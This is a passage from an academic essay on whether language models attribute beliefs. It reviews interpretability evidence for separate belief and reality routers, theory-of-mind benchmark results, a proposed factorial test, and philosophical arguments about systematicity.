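All three models answered with the cup's own believed colour in every case, and never with the colour from the other text. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect, changing an answer about the belief into the cup's own true colour. If both texts had used blue, copying the colour would have produced the same answer as copying the instruction.

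Belief and reality have separate routers. Using the wrong router produced at most 16% of the right one's effect in the three main models, under the 30% limit the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo. In the one model where they tried other wordings, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't tied to one verb.

A model might respond to a copied subspace without ever using it in ordinary processing. Steele and colleagues therefore also ran an *ablation*, in which they copied nothing and just removed the router's directions from a normal run:

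| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, reality | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reality | 77% | 2% |

The models shifted towards the competing answer, reporting the fact when asked about the belief and the belief when asked about the fact. Removing random directions, or the router for the other kind of question, had little effect. This is the best evidence that these models normally use the router, although Qwen's starting scores were low.

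In one control, copying the belief router into a question already about belief should have made no difference, but it partly disrupted Qwen's answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the copied activity differing slightly from what the model normally has at that point.

A different method gives a similar result. Wang and colleagues found an attention head in Pythia-1B that matters for questions about a person's false belief but not for questions about the fact. Disabling three other heads lowered accuracy about the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%. Models therefore seem to have separable parts for reporting a belief and for retaining the fact it contradicts.

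### Could the search have created the structure?

The search behind these results can find structure that isn't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some transformation makes the network look like a perfect implementation of the algorithm.

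The main assumption is that every layer preserves all the information in the input. A flexible enough transformation can then compute what the hypothesis predicts and set the layer's activity to whatever makes the network output that answer, so the structure is in the transformation and the network contributes little.

They also showed this in a language task, where a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". They tested the hypothesis that the model records whether the names come up in the same order the second time or in reverse. With a flexible non-linear transformation, the hypothesis fitted untrained models perfectly, though such models can't do the task.

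The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformation exists, but not that a search will find one that works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the transformations no longer fit. Linear transformations, unlike nonlinear ones, came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Even so, they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

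Steele and colleagues guard against this with linear transformations, random baselines and held-out items. The linear restriction seems reasonable for now, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable of this kind non-linearly.

More important, they rely on results that the search was not optimised to produce. A subspace trained to control answers about belief also controlled answers about reality, and neither of the two trained routers could replace the other. If the search had merely invented structure to fit one kind of question, there would be no reason to expect this pattern, or to expect directions whose removal severely damages the model's ordinary answers. The remaining weakness is that the held-out items come from the same few templates and colours, which makes them an easier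 test than Sutter and colleagues' new names.

### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A cup can also have a different colour in a painting, in a dream or in the past. Formal semantics treats these contexts separately because they follow different logics. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier held instead that they all come from one operation, in which a sentence opens a "mental space" and assigns values to things inside it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the companion to the belief paper, tests whether language models work this way.

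The researchers trained a subspace to control the colour in a hypothetical context ("if things were different, the flower would be white"), and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and other contexts. They scored it with a *transfer index*:

index = (transferred − random) / (own − random)

Each term is the share of answers that change as intended with a subspace trained on another context ("transferred"), a subspace trained on the same context ("own") or a random subspace ("random"). If these shares are 83%, 100% and 35%, the index is (0.83 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.74.

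The three models, each with about three billion parameters, had average indices of 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The researchers had decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, so two of the models only just qualify. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others, but a subspace trained on the past also worked for the future.

The small size of these models is a problem for the belief results in particular. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, did badly in the belief paper when a belief conflicted with reality, even when given worked examples. The researchers repeated the colour-mismatch control in this model and two larger ones, with a painting in place of a belief, and the router again mostly selected a context without transferring its colour.

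If one mechanism serves all these contexts, the model has a very reusable part, but that part isn't a concept of belief, because some of the contexts involve paintings, which don't believe anything. We also can't tell from these studies whether the models treat beliefs differently from Butterfill and Apperly's registrations, because none of the texts uses two names for one thing, like Charly and Samantha.

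Contexts differ somewhat within the shared mechanism. A probe trained on one context worked better on similar ones, scoring around 0.9 between belief and reported speech, for example, and between 0.53 and 0.76 across less similar contexts. But belief was no further from hypotheticals than from the other contexts.

### Adding an object to a context

The companion paper also tests directly whether two parts combine. If a model represents the cup in the painting by adding a part for the cup to a part for the painting, then

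vector for an object in a context ≈ average vector + part for the object + part for the context

The equation predicts that moving the cup from reality into the painting will change the cup's vector in the same way that moving the bowl changes the bowl's.

In all three models this sum accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation between vectors, and the parts for objects and contexts lay in largely different directions. A probe trained to tell the painting from reality at the word "cup" was 88% to 100% accurate at the word "bowl". Another probe, trained to tell reality from a film using some properties, such as hair or height, also worked for others. So the code for the context doesn't depend much on the object or on what the text says about it.

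This is the same kind of addition that Feng and Steinhardt proposed for binding IDs, and it is what a grid of recombinable thoughts would look like inside a model. The sum fits the vectors well, but this geometric finding doesn't show that the model would answer correctly if a researcher built the vector for a new pair by adding the parts.

### Contexts inside contexts

Some sentences combine contexts. For example, "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" combines the past with belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports that such sentences reuse the value slot but have their own router. The table shows how well subspaces transferred between each compound context and the simpler one it builds on, where 1 is full transfer.

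| Compound context | Value slot | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.02 or less |
| Painting inside a belief | 0.97 | 0.02 or less |

The slot results support recombination, since the same code for blue works at every level. The router results are harder to interpret. If the router for "used to believe" shared nothing with the routers for belief and for the past, the model would be treating the phrase as an idiom and would need a new router for every combination. But the search trained each router to distinguish the compound from its simpler relative, so it would pick out what differs between them and miss anything they share. The paper leaves open whether the new routers have parts.

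"Might believe" is an exception. When models were told that somebody might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, they often gave red as both the possible belief and the actual one.

Beliefs about beliefs appear to follow the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on what one person believes controlled answers about what another person thinks they believe at 90% of full strength, and the reverse transfer was complete. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer those questions from the first person's belief alone. The router test was better designed because it used texts with three colours, in which the nested belief differed from the simple one. The two kinds of belief had separate routers, which didn't transfer to each other at all. Steele and colleagues could run this test on only one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and they present both results as preliminary.

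### Naming a colour and reasoning from it

An attributor should be able to name the colour Anna has in mind and work out what follows from it, such as which cup Anna will pick up. If the model had a single part for the believed colour, changing that part should change both its answer about the colour and its prediction about the cup.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* includes an experiment on this question, though it isn't about belief. The model reads a text that states an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. The researchers trained one subspace to control the colour the model reports, and another to control its answer about who gets the object.

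| Subspace swapped | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on recipient | 29% | 100% |

After the first swap, Qwen said that a blue object was red but still gave it to Anna. The third model, Pythia-2.8b, couldn't apply the rule at all.

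At worst, this means that the model has separate representations of blue for talking and for reasoning, like the bee with two yellows. A milder explanation is that the model works in stages. The rule requires only knowing which pair of colours the object belongs to, and once the model has worked that out, changing the colour no longer affects its prediction. The layers fit this explanation. The researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, but at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3, where the colour swap changed half of the recipients. Trying the swap at earlier layers in Qwen would help decide between these explanations. Either way, a subspace that controls what a model says about Anna's belief may not control what it predicts she will do.

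### What about the believer?

Most of these results concern the content of a belief, and whether it is a belief at all. In the texts that set belief against reality, only one character has a belief, so a model could select "the belief" without representing whose it is. In the additive result, the "entity" is the cup, not the believer. One check used people as entities, but only described them, for example as large or clean. The researchers never changed the believer while keeping the content fixed, which a test of whether agent and content are independent would require.

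A router that selects belief over reality also isn't enough when people disagree. If Anna believes the cup is blue and Ben believes it is green, "answer with the belief" leaves two colours to choose from. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, it is still open whether any two contexts other than reality have separate routers. The evidence is mixed. A subspace trained on hypotheticals also works for beliefs, but the routers for past and present beliefs don't transfer to each other. Perhaps the part these contexts share represents only "not reality". That would be enough when a text contains only one such context, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish Anna's belief from Ben's.

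The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found could supply what is missing, since they use the believer's ordering ID to find the right content. Swapping that ID at the question gave the closest thing to direct evidence that the agent is represented separately, but they did this in a much larger model, with stories in which no two characters disagree about the same object. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be closely related to the pointer in a lookback, and say that confirming this would require intervening on the attention queries and keys.

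A direct test would copy the router from a question about the second believer in another text into a question about Anna. If the model then answered with Ben's colour, the router would select a believer. If the model still answered with Anna's, the router would probably encode only that the question is about a belief.

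## Whether belief attributions hold up for new pairings of agent and content

Slots, routers and lookbacks could in principle work for any believer and any belief. Researchers can use behavioural tests to look for pairings on which these mechanisms fail, but only if those pairings were absent from the model's training data. When a model has been trained on much of the web, it is hard to know which pairings were absent.

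### What can be new to a model that has read the web

| What is new | Example | What the model could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "Zorvan thinks the cup is blue" | A familiar story in which the name makes no difference |
| A pairing of known words | Carla and the blue cup, if the training text has each only in other attributions | Similar pairings, such as Clara and the blue cup |
| A story structure | The cup moves while Carla is out, but she can see it through a glass door | The usual ending of stories in which somebody leaves |
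| A depth of embedding | What Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks | The answer to a shorter question |

New pairings are easy to produce. Prakash and colleagues' lists of characters, objects and states allow about 112 million stories in which two people have conflicting beliefs about one object, and no training text contains more than a small part of these. But the stories could all have the same plot, which a model might have learned as a template with blanks for the names and objects. Filling in the blanks is itself a limited kind of recombination. It resembles what Aguilera Dreyse's imaginary modules do, since the parts work only inside the template.

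An invented name tests whether the model can add a row to its grid, as in Evans's test with the new name z. If the model fails, the cause may be the name itself, which the model reads as several unfamiliar fragments. A held-out cell of the grid tests a new pairing of an agent and a content that the model already handles in other attributions, so an unfamiliar word can't explain a failure. But researchers can only be sure that a cell was held out if they know what was in the training text. Lake and Baroni knew this because they trained their own small network. Most researchers who study belief in large language models use models that are already trained, so they test new stories and wordings and can only presume that the pairings are new.

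### "I believe" and "James believes"

The simplest change of agent keeps the content and replaces one believer with another. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Belief in the Machine* with a set of questions called KaBLE. In some, a user states a belief and asks whether he holds it. In others, the believer is a named person, such as James. The 15 models they tested were right 80.7% of the time on the third-person tasks and 54.4% on the first-person ones.

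The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and shows that they have trouble acknowledging a user's belief when it is false. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of the user's true beliefs but 64.4% of the false ones. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were over 90% and 14.4%.

This looks like a failure to recombine, because a model that can attribute a false belief to James and can identify the user should be able to attribute the same belief to the user. It also looks like the failure described earlier, in which a system corrects Dev's belief that seven is even instead of reporting it.

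A less interesting explanation is that models' accuracy depends on how the belief is phrased. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, using ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), 500 true and 500 false statements, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false.

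The models tended to deny that the user had the attitude he had just expressed when he believed a false statement or doubted a true one. The user is mistaken in both cases, so the models seem to have been answering the question of whether he was right.

Nguyen and Salim tested this by adding an instruction that required, permitted or forbade the model to check the facts. The table gives the average accuracy on false statements.

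| How the user put it | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The models' written reasoning also fits this explanation. On false statements, answers that included a fact-check were right 25% of the time, and those without one were right 76% of the time. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reducing attention to the statement while the model answered raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected its ability to judge whether the statement was true. The same intervention had little effect in most of the other models.

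The low scores mostly don't show that the models are unable to attribute a false belief to the user, because a single sentence of instruction recovers much of the loss and couldn't supply a missing ability. The high scores are harder to interpret. The correct answer is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%, and forbidding fact-checks may simply have made the models more likely to agree. Asking the models whether some users believe the opposite of what they said would test for this, and Nguyen and Salim suggest a similar test for later work.

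Their sample includes Qwen 3.5, which came out in 2026, so the first-person weakness persists in models newer than those in the original study. They didn't test beliefs attributed to James or any other third person, or include the leading closed models, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models still treat first-person and third-person believers differently. Even a large difference between "I" and "James" would be poor evidence about agents in general, because the model is also trying to help the user, and so might correct the user's belief but only report James's.

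### One character's ignorance affects another's belief

Comparing two characters in the same story is fairer. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages written for an earlier study. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it while the first is either present or away. The passage then breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places, and balanced the order in which the passages mentioned those places.

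In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. The average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, while 613 people who each completed one passage reached 82.7%. Accuracy increased by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", even when John had seen everything. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful, so word statistics alone would produce this tendency. The verb's effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, but the effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models. Word statistics might therefore explain the effect of the verb in people, but the results from these models are not evidence that word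 statistics also explain how people keep track of who saw what.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* changes the agent in these passages. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The new question is about Marta instead of David, and she can't be wrong about where the wine is because she moved it herself. OLMo 2 13B, one of the best models in the larger study, still leaned towards "garage" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", and did so more strongly when David had been away than when he had watched Marta move the wine.

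Of the behavioural results, this one comes closest to a real failure of recombination. David's ignorance has affected the answer about Marta. Part of the error comes from the verb, which shifted the probabilities more than twice as much as David's absence did. The model may have learned that a story in which somebody leaves usually ends with a question about that person, and that "thinks" calls for the first location. This would be a template that accepts any name, including the wrong one. But OLMo 2 13B is a small model from 2024, and Marta differs from David in what she did as well as in who she is.

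### Familiar stories with a detail changed

In 2023, Ullman kept the standard plot but changed a detail that should change the answer, such as by making a closed container transparent or having a trusted friend tell the character what was inside. GPT-3.5 passed the standard versions but failed these. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 using a wider range of tests. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

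Those models are now obsolete and the alterations are widely available online, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude, all of which reason in writing before they answer. Excluding two of the alterations, these models scored between 85% and 100%. Claude scored 100%, but only 70% with its reasoning switched off. In one story it got wrong without reasoning, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer when asked why.

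Nearly every model failed the two remaining alterations completely. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and then Adu comes back. Because the flower is on the suitcase, not inside it, Adu should notice it as soon as he walks in. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues argue that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. Whether or not that explains the error, the model can combine Adu with either content. It answers as if Adu couldn't see the suitcase, so it has either misjudged what he can see or matched the story to the usual plot and overlooked the details. The expected answer is also debatable, since Adu might walk straight to the chest before looking around.

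Some models have the opposite problem of seeing false beliefs everywhere. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, which used a reworded set of stories like Sally and Anne's:

| Model | False beliefs right | True beliefs right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
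| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score rose by 37 points on false beliefs and fell by 37 points on true ones. The extra reasoning seems to have changed which answer it gave more often, without making it better at telling the two cases apart. On a test with only false beliefs, it would have appeared to have near-perfect theory of mind. Longer reasoning did help o1, whose score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with almost no loss on false ones.

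*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* identifies the same risk in stories about social blunders, where the speaker never knows that the remark will hurt. A model that always attributes ignorance gets every such story right, which might explain LLaMA2-70B's perfect score. To address this, the study used three versions of each new story, in which the remark suggests that the speaker didn't know, suggests that she did, or suggests neither.

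Having a program write the stories varies their structure more systematically. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines simple actions, such as entering a room, salting an apple or texting a friend, and records what each character believes after every step. It then searches for the sequences that are hardest for models. On some of these, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time.

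A search for failures produces a low score, so GPT-4o's 9% doesn't measure how often it goes wrong on ordinary stories. Still, the requirement is that an attributor can handle *every* pairing of agent and content, and a search can find gaps that a random sample would miss. ExploreToM searches for difficult sequences of events, but the same method could search for difficult combinations of person and belief.

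### A right answer with the wrong beliefs behind it

All of these tests score the answer to a question about one belief. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) instead asks models to list the relevant beliefs of everyone in a story. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs and facts. The score combines the share of the model's entries that match the reference list with the share of reference entries that the model found.

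The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100. All the models recovered the facts of a story more reliably than the beliefs of particular people. When Bawatneh and colleagues supplied the beliefs and asked the models to classify them, one of the hardest tasks was judging whether a piece of information was private, shared or public, on which accuracy ranged from 56% to 75%.

The overall scores depend heavily on the marking method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, GPT-5 decided which entries matched, and replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. Lists of beliefs are also open-ended, unlike lists of stated facts, so part of the difference in scores between facts and beliefs may come from disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing.

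The individual cases are more persuasive. Some models answered every question about a story correctly, yet listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was away. Suppose Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is out. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the box, and still list Bob as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. A correct answer about one pairing of agent and content is therefore weak evidence about closely related pairings. But giving a character knowledge of an event she missed is again a mistake about what she had access to, and it doesn't show that the model is unable to pair her with the right belief.

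### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM answered questions about long chains of mental states at or near adult level. De Haan and colleagues used a similar test, asking models whether statements such as "Hannah thought Ama knew that Abi had gone home sick" were true of a story. Claude made no mistakes on statements of up to five levels. But a model may not need to follow the whole chain to answer correctly, because guessing gets half of such answers right and one wrong detail can make a long statement false.

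Hi-ToM offers 15 possible answers to each question, which makes guessing much less useful. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, gave four models 80 Hi-ToM questions at each depth and let them reason step by step:

| Believers in the question | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
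| 2 | 60% | 93% | 89% | 65% |
| 3 | 69% | 85% | 84% | 63% |
| 4 | 71% | 84% | 85% | 59% |

They then had the models follow a fixed procedure. Suppose the question is where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks the melon is. The model turns the story into a list of events and the facts that hold after each one. It makes Elizabeth's version of the list by deleting what she couldn't observe and carrying her earlier beliefs forward. It then makes Isabella's version from Elizabeth's, not from the original story. The answer is the melon's location at the end of Isabella's version.

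With this procedure, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 got every question right at every depth. An ordinary program did some of the updating, but GPT-5.4 still scored 100% when it did all the updating itself. When it kept only a list of the events each person had observed, without the resulting facts, its score fell to 93%. Its failures without the procedure therefore look like bookkeeping errors. GPT-5.4 can represent what it needs at each step, but doesn't reliably carry out the steps in the right order unless told to.

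The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because few of Hi-ToM's four-believer questions need a separate event for each believer. Even GPT-6 Sol struggled with two believers on You and colleagues' harder questions when it had to answer immediately. Lei and colleagues' procedure also supplies the recursion. The model produces each person's version of events, but the researchers decided that Isabella's version should be derived from Elizabeth's.

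The procedure didn't remove mistakes about what information a person had access to. In FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, models sometimes answered as if a person who had heard only the end of a conversation knew everything said earlier.

Games avoid familiar stories altogether. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 adapted to each depth and did better than the human players. This makes it less likely that models succeed at embedding only because the plots are familiar. But the game has only one opponent at a time and three possible moves, so it can't test new pairings of person and belief.

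### Slips and gaps

Researchers have to test the same attribution more than once to tell occasional slips from permanent gaps. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, although they were studying whether models can plan to give people particular beliefs.

Slater and colleagues started with 24 basic goals. Each is to give someone a true or false belief about where an object or person is, which container holds an object, what state an object is in, or what someone believes about one of these things. They combined up to three of these at a time to make 120 goals, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. The model pursues a goal by sending people in and out of rooms and moving things while they are away. Slater and colleagues set each goal in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding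 reception, which made 600 tasks. They also turned each task into a set of ordinary questions about a story in which the same beliefs arise.

GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. On the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs, its results in the two versions were as follows:

| | Questions all right | At least one question wrong |
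|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved | 276 | 74 |
| Goal missed | 62 | 28 |

If GPT-5 could not represent certain combinations of beliefs, it should fail both versions of the tasks that require them. It failed both versions of 28 tasks, and we would expect about 21 (90 × 102 / 440) if failures on the two versions were independent. Most of its failures therefore look like slips, though a few of the 28 could still reflect combinations it cannot represent.

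Slater and colleagues also report that the models' success varied more between settings than people's did, and suggest that the models may rely on associations between words. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5, whose success rates on false-belief tasks had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings. With 88 such tasks per setting, a model with a constant 80% chance of success could show a variance of about 0.0018 (0.8 × 0.2 / 88) by luck alone. Across all the models combined, the hotel was slightly easier than the government building and the wedding slightly harder, so the setting may have some effect. The people's names stayed the same in every setting, so the experiment varied the contents of the beliefs but not the agents.

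### A factorial test

These studies leave much of the demand untested. None swaps two people's roles while keeping everything else the same, as in "Anna thinks Ben is lying" and "Ben thinks Anna is lying". They test a change of agent only with believers who also differ in some other way, such as the user and James, or the person who left and the person who moved the wine. Slater and colleagues' combined goals can involve several people's beliefs at once, but their results don't isolate cases where two people disagree about the same object. There is more evidence on change of content and embedding, but it isn't broken down by pairing.

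A factorial experiment could supply most of the missing evidence by crossing every agent with every content. With 20 agents and 20 contents, it would have 400 cells. The agents would have invented names, so the model's original training couldn't have included any of their beliefs. The contents would range from the ordinary, such as that a cup is blue, to the absurd, such as that seven is even. Each story would have two agents who disagree, and the model would have to say what each one believes, so the rule "give the belief and not the fact" wouldn't be enough to answer correctly.

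The researcher trains an open-weight model on stories that fill half the cells of the grid, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, so that every agent appears with ten contents and every content with ten agents. Training therefore covers all the names and contents, and the other 200 cells differ from the trained ones only in the pairing. The researcher should also test the model before this training, because practice on half the grid might teach it to recombine, as Lake and Baroni's training was meant to do.

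With ten different stories for each cell, the researcher can fit the model's answers to

log-odds of a right answer in cell (i, j) = m + aᵢ + cⱼ + rᵢⱼ − h × (1 if the cell was held out, otherwise 0)

Here m is the overall level, aᵢ is how easy agent i is, and cⱼ is how easy content j is. A low aᵢ means that the model has trouble with one agent whatever she believes, perhaps because it processes her name poorly. The penalty h is how much a new pairing generally lowers performance, and rᵢⱼ is the effect specific to one cell. A system with reusable parts should have h close to zero and values of rᵢⱼ no more spread out than chance would produce, while a list would have a large h.

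Ten stories per cell are enough to distinguish occasional errors from consistent failure on particular cells. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering any story correctly, while another always gets 360 of the 400 cells right and the other 40 wrong. Both score 90%, but the second model has 40 cells with no right answers. For the first model, the chance that a given cell has five or fewer right answers out of ten is about 0.0016, so we would expect fewer than one such cell in the whole grid.

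The faults that complicate existing studies each need a control:

| Possible fault | Control |
|---|---|
| Misjudging who saw what | State the belief outright in half the stories. In the rest, also ask who saw the event. |
| Following the verb | Ask what the agent thinks in half the questions, and what she will do in the others. |
| Preferring one kind of answer | Use as many true beliefs as false ones, and report the scores separately. |
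| Checking the facts | Ask separately what is true, and count how often that answer replaces the belief. |
| Losing track of a long text | Add filler to some stories, and see whether the same cells fail. |

Testing role exchange requires a second grid, with the 20 agents along both sides. The grid has 380 cells, excluding beliefs about oneself, and each cell has a counterpart in which the same two people swap roles. A model that only records who and what appeared in a story will give the same answer for both cells. The researcher can hold out one cell from each pair, so that the model is trained on what Anna thinks of Ben but not on what Ben thinks of Anna.

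The main grid needs 4,000 stories, and KaBLE already has 13,000 questions, so size isn't an obstacle. Writing stories that suit every cell is harder, because a plot that explains how someone came to think a cup is blue won't explain how they came to think seven is even. Stating the beliefs outright avoids this problem, but then the test shows only whether a model can store and use a belief, not whether it can work one out.

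## Whether this kind of binding satisfies the constraint

Someone who thinks that language models meet the demand on belief attribution could argue as follows:

1. Attributing beliefs requires recombinable abilities to think of agents and of contents.
2. A mechanism that works the same way whatever fills the two positions is such an ability.
3. Transformers have a mechanism of this kind.
4. So transformers meet the requirement.

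This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because recombination is necessary but not sufficient for attributing beliefs. A model could meet the requirement and still, like the abacus, not think about anybody. The argument also depends heavily on the word "whatever". Prakash and colleagues traced their lookbacks mostly in stories with one plot and no disagreements, which is good evidence of a shared mechanism but doesn't show how widely it applies.

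### Does attribution require this much?

Evans allowed that his constraint might be an ideal that people only approximate. If so, premise 1 is too strong as it stands, since nobody's abilities recombine completely. A weaker requirement would be easier for models to meet, but meeting it would be less impressive.

The concession is also smaller than it looks. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, points out that for Evans and Fodor, a thought either has recombinable parts or it doesn't. How many recombinations a thinker can manage, however, is a matter of degree. A person or model that fails on a few combinations can therefore still have thoughts with recombinable parts. A few failed cells in the grid of agents and contents wouldn't refute premise 3, though success only near the training examples would count against it.

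Premise 1 might also be weaker than Evans's constraint. His constraint implies that anyone who can think that Carla believes the cup holds coffee can also think that Carla is tall, if they know what being tall is. A system that only tracked beliefs could satisfy Premise 1 without meeting this constraint. It could pair every agent with every content but be unable to use its concept of Carla in any other thought, much like the isolated modules that Aguilera Dreyse imagines.

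Language models run the opposite risk. They use the same kind of binding for homes, foods and the contents of boxes, so the mechanism may be too general to have anything to do with belief in particular.

### Pairing words and understanding beliefs

An ordering ID can link Carla to coffee whether she has a belief about it, spills it or sells it. For Evans, thinking that Carla believes the cup holds coffee also requires knowing what it would be for that to be true.

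Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a device lights up whenever something is F. Its owner could sort things into those that are F and those that aren't, but if she had no idea what follows from being F, she would only be applying an empty label. A model that answered "coffee" when asked about Carla's belief, but could do nothing else with the answer, would likewise be applying an empty label. It couldn't infer, for example, that Carla will be surprised to taste tea.

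Models can often predict what a character will do, so they aren't quite like this. But the part of a model that determines its answers about a belief may not be the part it uses for reasoning, as the colour swap in Qwen2.5-3B suggested. Experiments that only measure how interventions change those answers could miss this.

Transformer binding easily meets the weak standard that Carruthers accepts, but so does a creature with two unconnected concepts of yellow. Even if Evans's standard is too strict, then, meeting the weaker one doesn't show that a single ability is used many times, which premise 2 requires.

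Camp's view is more useful. On her account, we understand even the idea of a pregnant poem by working out what would follow if a poem were pregnant, so a model would have to draw consequences from any pairing of agent and content. She also requires thoughts that don't depend on the present stimulus. A model's attributions always start from a prompt, but a model asked to invent a story can give its characters beliefs that nobody supplied. If a bee can think of wax only inside the hive, it has less independence than this. By Camp's standard, then, binding is part of the required ability, and the model must also be able to use the attributions that binding produces.

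A deeper version of the worry is that binding concerns words and not people. Millière and Buckner note that a representation must be able to be wrong, and that many theories explain this by its function, meaning what a history of selection shaped it to do. A network's history of selection is its training, and training on next-word prediction seems to select for states that track words. But Millière and Buckner also report Mollo and Millière's argument that later training on human preferences, which rewards factual accuracy, can give states the function of tracking the world.

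If that is right, the same lookback could be about words in a newly trained model and about people after further training, even if the mechanism hadn't changed. This is odd, though theories of this kind seem to imply it. Carla doesn't exist, so it is also unclear what tracking the world would mean in her case.

Whatever the right theory, we can test in practice whether an error is a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe the test for grammar. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe decodes "plural" from the model's internal state, and shifting that state to "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject's number.

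The same could be done for belief. Suppose that, for one story, the model wrongly answers that Carla believes the cup holds beer. If the pointer at the last token encodes "first person", and changing it to "second person" produces "coffee", the model selected the wrong believer. If the pointer was already correct, the error occurred later. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that their models answered correctly, so their results don't show which kind of error is common.

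### Mixed signals and crowded texts

One objection to premise 3 is that retrieval doesn't obviously work "whatever fills the positions", as the argument needs it to. Models look things up by order, by the particular word that fills a position and by a pointer to the answer, and the order signal becomes less precise when a text describes many similar things.

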